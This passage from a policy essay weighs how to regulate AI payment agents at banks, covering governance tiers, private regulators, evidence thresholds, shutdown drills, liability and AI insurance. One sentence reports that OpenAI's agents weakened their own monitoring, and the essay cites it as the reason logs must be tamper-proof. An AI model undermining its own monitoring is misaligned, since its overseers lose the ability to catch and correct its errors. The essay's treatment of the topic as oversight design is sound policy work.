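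VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. This concern is a reason to cover small developers, but it counts against Anthropic's exemption as much as against Sacks's position. Karpf (2026) raises the opposite objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

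The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed the law, so there is no outcome to judge. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes allege capture to serve their own interests. Both sides have interests in this dispute, since Anthropic could afford to comply and Sacks comes from venture capital, which funds start-ups. But his point about fixed costs doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it also applies to banks.

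### Large firms and small ones

A scheme can be unfair even if the regulator is completely independent. Suppose two banks have equally good controls, and each would save 50p per payment by dropping human approval. Each would also have to spend £200,000 a year on tests, records and staff time to demonstrate its governance.

| | Large bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent payments a year | 5 million | 200,000 |
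| Saving from dropping approval | £2.5m | £100,000 |
| Cost of demonstrating governance | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Net gain | £2.3m | −£100,000 |

A bank must handle more than 400,000 payments a year to recover the cost of applying for latitude, so only large banks apply. The scheme therefore sorts banks by size rather than by the quality of their governance. Large banks can then use their lower costs to win customers from small ones. Basel II favoured large banks in much the same way.

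Defenders of the proposal can reply that uniform rules burden small firms too. Lai says smaller banks could struggle with the Hong Kong guidance, which offers no extra latitude to anyone. If every bank that runs an agent had to produce evidence costing £200,000, the small bank would have to pay or give up its agent. Under governance tiers, it can keep the agent and have staff approve the payments.

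The reply applies to uniform paperwork but not to every uniform rule. If every bank had to have a person approve each payment, the cost would scale with the number of payments, and small banks would be at no disadvantage. A regulator that wants governance tiers could reduce the problem by running the tests itself and charging banks according to their size. Small banks that buy the same agent could also share the cost of testing it. The lack of any effect among Alberta's smallest employers suggests that asking small banks for less evidence is riskier.

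Even banks of the same size may get different treatment. The American examiners used the same rating system and still disagreed about the same banks, and AI governance has no rating system as settled as theirs. If two teams of supervisors judge payment agents, a bank's latitude could depend on which team assesses it. The regulator could have both teams assess a few of the same banks each year and investigate when their grades differ.

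### Outsiders, published reasons and rotation

Ayres and Braithwaite's main remedy for capture is to give a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same power to take the firm to court. For the payment agent, this group might be an association of small suppliers. It would see the test results, attend the meeting at which the bank asks to drop human approval, and be able to sue if the regulator ignored a run of missing payments. The bank would then have to win over both the association and the regulator.

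The group could also be captured, particularly if it relies on the industry for money or expertise. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want rival groups to be able to compete for its seat. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and advocacy, and more technical expertise in government and civil society. The group would also have to keep some secrets, because a detailed account of how a bank catches forged invoices would be very useful to a forger. Its own members could not then check what it had agreed to.

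Publishing the reasons for each decision is a cheaper safeguard. The FCA already has to publish the waivers it grants unless it considers publication inappropriate or unnecessary. If a regulator had to explain why one bank's agent may act alone and another's may not, the second bank could point to any inconsistency. The published reasons should also record any objections by the regulator's specialists. Had the FAA done this, outsiders could have asked why its managers overruled the engineers on the rudder cables. However, busy officials may copy their reasons from the bank's application, which would give the bank's own case the regulator's authority.

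Rotating supervisors breaks up friendships with bank staff, but it can make supervisors more dependent on the bank. A new supervisor may need a year to understand how a bank's AI agent works, and the people best placed to explain it work for the bank. It might be better to leave specialist supervisors in place and have someone from another team decide whether the bank keeps its latitude, since that person would have no earlier decision to defend.

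### Licensed private regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes moving much of the work of regulation out of government. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators, which would compete for customers. Each AI company or deployer would have to sign up with one and follow its technical requirements. The government would check whether the private regulators achieve the results, and suspend or revoke the licence of any that doesn't.

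The nearest existing example is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield thinks competition is essential because it would attract investment in better ways of testing AI and would let the government close one private regulator without leaving the industry unsupervised.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators would be tempted to go easy on their customers. She argues that a regulator that lost its licence would lose its whole business, and that fees and investment would pay for expertise that public agencies often lack. The government would also have fewer private regulators to watch than firms, and the regulators would have a reason to report one another's failings. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may well be less likely. She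 developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is part of the industry these regulators would oversee.

The auditors in Gujarat are a reason for doubt, since the plants chose and paid them and the threat of being struck off did not keep them honest. Hadfield says her model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators. The government could compare private regulators by counting duplicate payments, but that method would not show which of them was allowing agents that might one day start a bank run. A lax regulator could therefore gain customers for years before anything went wrong.

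The fourth premise is also still needed, because someone has to be willing to remove a licence. If one private regulator covered half the country's banks, the government might hesitate to suspend it, because those banks would all have to find a replacement at once. Hadfield would require private regulators to make switching easy and would want enough of them for real competition. Small banks might gain most if this worked, because a private regulator could develop a test once and spread the cost over all its customers.

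## How much evidence should earn latitude, and how it is withdrawn

Any regulator, public or private, will pass some deployers that should have failed. The fifth premise is that the gains from latitude exceed the harm from these mistakes, and a rough calculation shows the conditions under which this would hold.

### The cost of false passes

Suppose 100 deployers want latitude and 30 of them are well governed. Letting an agent act alone saves labour worth 10 units a year at each firm. The agent does no extra harm at the well governed firms, but at the other 70 it does an average of 25 units of harm a year, a net loss of 15 units per firm. The regulator relies on the audit described earlier, which passes 90% of well governed firms and 40% of the rest.

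| Policy | Well governed firms with latitude | Poorly governed firms with latitude | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latitude for everyone | 30 | 70 | 300 − 1,050 = −750 |
| Latitude for firms that pass the audit | 27 | 28 | 270 − 420 = −150 |
| The same, with a cap on the agent | 27 | 28 | 270 − 140 = +130 |

Without a cap, the regulator would do better to refuse every firm, even though the audit rejects most of the poorly governed ones. Each false pass loses one and a half times what a correct pass gains, and there are slightly more false passes than correct ones. To break even, the audit could pass at most 18 of the 70 poorly governed firms, or about 26%.

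A cap on the money an agent can move makes the scheme's net value positive without any improvement in the audit. In the last row, it cuts the harm from 25 to 15 and leaves the gain at 10, so each false pass produces a net loss of 5. A real cap would also reduce the gain by sending some payments back to staff, but the scheme's net value stays positive as long as the gain is above about 7.6.

These numbers are all invented. The calculation also assumes that audits are free, that the harm from one firm doesn't depend on what the others do, that a poorly governed firm that passes the audit keeps its latitude all year, and that no firm changes its behaviour. The last assumption biases the result most against the proposal. If ten of the 70 poorly governed firms fixed their controls to earn latitude, the uncapped scheme's result would rise from −150 to zero, before counting the cost of the fixes.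 A scheme that leads firms to improve can therefore work with a less accurate audit than one that only separates well-governed firms from poorly governed ones.

### Evidence about rare failures

The regulator could also reduce false passes by asking for more evidence. The rarer the failures have to be, the more evidence it needs.

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong, and each payment is independent of the others. The chance that *n* payments in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator wants the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, so it sets this chance to 5%:

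(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean payments, the regulator can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 payments, the bank needs about 30,000 clean ones. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the bank then needs about 47,000 payments.

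A payment counts as clean only if someone has confirmed it was correct. If the bank's checks find only half the errors, the bank needs twice as many payments to support the same claim.

Enough of the payments also have to test the risk in question. A bank whose agent makes 200,000 payments a year reaches 30,000 in about eight weeks, but if one invoice in 1,000 is forged, only about 30 of those payments test whether the agent can spot a forgery. An agent that caught all 30 could still be missing nearly one forgery in ten, so the regulator has to add forgeries of its own. It can't learn from ordinary payments how an agent would respond to a rumour that a bank is insolvent, and it can't stage enough financial panics to find out.

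The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the invoices are independent. If the 30,000 invoices consist of 300 types, each with 100 near-identical copies, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials, and the bound goes back up to 1%. Fraudsters make this worse, because once one forgery works they send more like it. The agent's behaviour may also change during the count, so payments from January may be poor evidence about the agent in June.

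A model update can restart the count from zero, since the clean payments came from a different system. New models appear so often that a bank that always switched to the newest one might never finish counting. The bank can recover much of the evidence by rerunning its stored invoices on the new model, but those invoices contain only tricks that fraudsters have already tried, so it should also test the model on new kinds of forgery.

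### Three tiers for a payment agent

Safin and Balta put payments in the highest of their five levels of agency because a payment is costly to undo. A draft or pending record is one level lower because an employee can still change it. A scheme for payment agents can use this distinction by letting the agent send small payments but only draft large ones.

The 3/*n* rule suggests how large "small" can be. In the earlier example, dropping human approval saved a bank 50p per payment. The regulator might ask for enough evidence to be confident that the average loss per payment is no greater than that:

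payment limit × 3/*n* ≤ 50p

A limit of £500 then requires 3,000 clean payments, and a limit of £5,000 requires 30,000. This calculation is cautious in treating every payment as if it were at the limit and every wrong payment as a total loss, but it leaves out knock-on harm, such as a supplier that fails because its money went to a forger.

Here is one scheme on these lines, for the bank with 200,000 payments a year:

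| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment without approval | None | £500 | £5,000 |
| Most the agent may pay alone in a day | None | £100,000 | £1m |
| Clean payments needed to enter | None | 3,000 over at least three months | 30,000 over at least six months in tier 2 |
| Different forged invoices the agent must catch to enter | None | 60 | 300 |
| Other evidence needed to enter | Working logs and a shutdown drill | Unannounced shutdown drill | Unannounced drill, and staff who can take over payments |

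A bank moves up one tier at a time, as companies do with California's permits for driverless cars. While the bank is in tier 2, its agent still prepares payments between £500 and £5,000 for an employee to approve. The bank can record what the agent would have paid and use those cases as evidence for tier 3. Without them, its only evidence would come from smaller payments.

The minimum periods matter because the bank could collect 3,000 payments in four working days. A three-month period at least includes several month-ends and some change in fraudsters' methods.

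The regulator chooses the auditor, because auditors in Gujarat reported far more pollution once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. The auditor sends the forgeries without warning, because Volkswagen's cars passed an emissions test that the company could predict. The caps on daily totals apply however good the evidence is, for the same reason that the output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital.

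Permission to use tier 2 or 3 expires after a year, so it lapses if the supervisor does nothing. This guards against inaction like that of the American safety regulator, which left sites in its programme for exemplary workplaces even after workers had died there. To renew its permission, the bank needs new evidence; a letter saying that nothing has changed is not enough.

Inspections are random and equally likely in every tier, because in Harrington's model the violations happen in the lenient group. By the 3/*n* rule, an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen payments has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of all payments are wrong.

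A bank has some duties in every tier. It must keep its logs on a system that the agent can't alter, because OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring. It must count wrong payments by the regulator's method, because it could otherwise define errors in a way that hides them. It must compensate anyone who loses money. Its agents must stay within an hourly limit that applies to the whole industry, because no bank can show that its agent is safe in combination with other banks' agents.

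Safin and Balta distinguish two ways of involving a person. A checkpoint always stops the agent at the same step, while escalation lets the agent decide when it needs help. Both are useful, but the tiers rely on checkpoints because an agent that has mistaken a forged invoice for a real one has no reason to escalate.

### Stepping down

With an automatic trigger, the supervisor doesn't have to decide against a familiar bank. But if the trigger is too sensitive, good banks will be penalized for bad luck. Suppose the auditor sends every bank 60 new forgeries each quarter. The table shows how often an agent that misses 0.5% of forgeries and one that misses 5% would each lose a tier.

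| Trigger | Agent that misses 0.5% | Agent that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One missed forgery in a quarter | 26% | 95% |
| Two missed forgeries in a quarter | 4% | 81% |

With the first trigger, a bank with a good agent would lose a tier about once a year, and might reasonably decide that latitude wasn't worth the trouble. With the second, it would lose a tier about once in seven years, while a bank with the weak agent would keep its tier for less than four months on average. That is fast enough to matter in the cost model, where even the uncapped scheme breaks even if false passes lose their latitude within about seven and a half months, assuming harm builds up at a constant rate over the year.

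The full set of triggers might be:

- Two missed forgeries in a quarter move the bank down one tier.
- A gap in the logs, a disabled monitor or an undisclosed change of model moves it to tier 1 the same day.
- An error that the bank finds and reports itself has no effect on its tier if the bank corrects it within a month. Otherwise banks would have a reason not to look.
- If the same fault appears at several banks, the regulator lowers the limits for every bank that uses the model, without treating any of them as at fault.

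The first trigger takes away only one tier because banks that had already incurred most of the penalty for their trading models seemed to become less careful. The bank can appeal, but it stays in the lower tier until the appeal is over. To move back up, it has to collect the evidence again.

None of this works if the bank has no one left to approve payments, so a bank in tier 3 has to be able to run tier 2 immediately and tier 1 within, say, a week. Keeping enough staff trained and available uses up part of the 50p saving, and some banks will find that tier 2 suits them better.

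The EU's AI Act provides a partial precedent. A deployer of a high-risk system must suspend it when there is reason to think it may present a risk, and Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, unlike most of the deployer's other duties. They also suggest that people overseeing an agent will need its logs in real time and perhaps the authority to suspend it. But the Act leaves the deployer to judge whether there is reason to suspend, and its high-risk list doesn't include payment agents.

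### Uniform rules and risk tiers

The simplest alternative is to require an employee to approve every payment at every bank. This scores zero in the cost model, which is better than an uncapped scheme with a 40% false-pass rate. The rule doesn't rely on the regulator's judgement, so banks can't game an assessment or lobby for a better one. Its main drawback is that the 30 firms that could have managed without approval lose the saving. Employees who approve hundreds of correct payments a day may also stop reading them.

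Risk tiers alone would let every bank's agent make small payments and require approval for larger ones. Suppose a limit of £100 leaves a gain of 4 at every firm and reduces the harm at a poorly governed firm to 5, for a net loss of 1 there. If all 100 firms use their agents, the 30 well-governed firms and 70 poorly governed firms together produce 30 × 4 − 70 × 1 = +50.

That is less than the +130 from the capped scheme with an audit, but the regulator has audited no one. If each audit costs more than 0.8 units, risk tiers do better. They also suit small banks, which can't spread the cost of producing evidence over millions of payments. Under risk tiers, a model update doesn't affect a bank's entitlement.

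Risk tiers do worse when banks differ a lot, because a bank that catches every forgery has the same £100 limit as one that has never tested its agent. Reed and colleagues similarly find the AI Act's process rules both too broad and too narrow. A requirement that makes sense for credit scoring may be useless elsewhere, while risks that nobody anticipated in 2024 fall outside the strictest class. A money limit has less of this problem than a list of uses, because it applies whatever causes a wrong payment.

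### Strict liability

Under the third rival proposal, any bank could run its agent as it liked but would have to pay for all the harm the agent did, however careful the bank had been. The law would also require the bank to carry insurance so that it could pay.

In the cost model, strict liability could outperform every other approach, because a bank knows more about its own controls than any auditor does. If each bank keeps the full gain of 10 and pays for the full harm, a well governed bank will use the agent and a poorly governed one, which would owe 25, will not. The result is 30 × 10 = +300 without any audits.

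But this depends on how much of the harm the bank has to pay for. A poorly governed bank refrains from using its agent only if it expects to pay more than 10 of the 25 units, or 40%. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, each bank expects to pay 7.5, so all 70 poorly governed banks use their agents and the result falls to −750.

The share might be low for several reasons. A supplier may not notice an underpayment, or may not think it worth a lawsuit. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the system's developer, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly or gave it too much access. A strict rule against the bank would spare the victim that dispute, since the bank would pay first and argue with its supplier afterwards.

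This would be a change from current law. Reed and colleagues explain that a firm's legal responsibility for an agent or machine usually depends on whether the firm could foresee the risk and what precautions it took. A victim may therefore have to show what the bank should have known about a system the bank itself finds hard to predict.

The EU has moved towards strict liability, but mostly for manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive makes them pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Inside Privacy notes that it covers AI and other software. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for writing it into national law. The directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, so a company whose payment went to a forger would have to rely on its contract or other law. Updates also matter, since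 a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### Insurance in 2026

Compulsory insurance protects victims if a bank can't pay. Whether it also makes banks careful depends on whether the insurer can tell them apart.

Suppose an insurer charges every bank the same premium, equal to the average harm. If 70 of the 100 banks each cause 25 units of harm, the premium is 17.5. No bank will pay 17.5 to gain 10, so even the well governed ones keep their staff, and the result is zero. If the insurer uses the regulator's audit and covers only the 55 banks that pass, the premium falls to 12.7, which is still too high. Capping the agent as well lowers the premium to 7.6. The 55 banks then buy cover, and the result is +130, the same as under the regulator.

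An insurer is therefore better than a regulator only to the extent that it assesses firms better or monitors them more closely afterwards. It has a reason to try, since it pays when it passes a firm it should have failed. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues for making insurers the main enforcers. They would refuse to cover uncertified systems, which would make those systems commercially unusable, and would require authorisation to be withdrawn after incidents. Boddy and Joseph propose that insurers charge more for agents that act more independently, but they have not yet tested their measure of independence.

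Insurance also weakens the incentive that liability creates, because an insured bank has less reason to prevent losses. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that this can happen unless liability depends on verified limits on what the agent can do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, set premiums firm by firm, monitor behaviour or refuse to pay when a customer breaks the terms. But they have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information.

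Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that markets do little to prevent, and the least with small risks and faulty products, where a firm already stands to lose customers. He is writing about the developers of the most powerful models. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), though it did not fund the research. If he is right, requiring every bank to insure against misdirected invoices would compensate suppliers without making banks much more careful.

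Older insurance policies often don't mention AI. Rosanes reports an estimate by AIUC that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies, but notes that the company has a commercial interest in specialist cover. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but that no one yet knows how many will use them.

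Those standard exclusions concern injury, damaged property and advertising, so they would rarely affect a payment agent. An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more relevant because it removes AI from policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' liability.

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Among the entries where insurers had taken a visible position, slightly more than half were offers of cover and about a fifth were exclusions. The study relied on public descriptions, so the contracts may be less generous. Armilla offers up to $25 million of specialist cover, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own AIUC-1 standard.

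Even a bank with insurance may not know whether its policy would cover a loss. Leung and colleagues find that when criminals use a fake video of an executive to obtain a transfer, a policy may cover the cost of responding, but coverage for the lost money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. A forged invoice that fools an agent could raise the same question. *Gallagher Re*, an article on the reinsurance broker's research, reports a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

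Insurers find these risks hard to price because they have few past claims to learn from and because one fault can produce thousands of claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes an entire production run of defective goods. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, says the main obstacles include very large possible losses and the fact that customers know more about their own risks than insurers do. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a summary of the AIUC report, argues that cover in the billions is possible by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on matters such as incident data and standards.

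The available cover is already large enough for a payment agent within the tier 3 limits. The agent can pay out at most £1 million a day by itself, so even a fortnight of undetected fraud would fall within the limit of either specialist policy. Liability and insurance also compensate the supplier that lost its money, which no tier does. A run on a bank is harder to insure against. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses when one model fails at many firms, because insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time.
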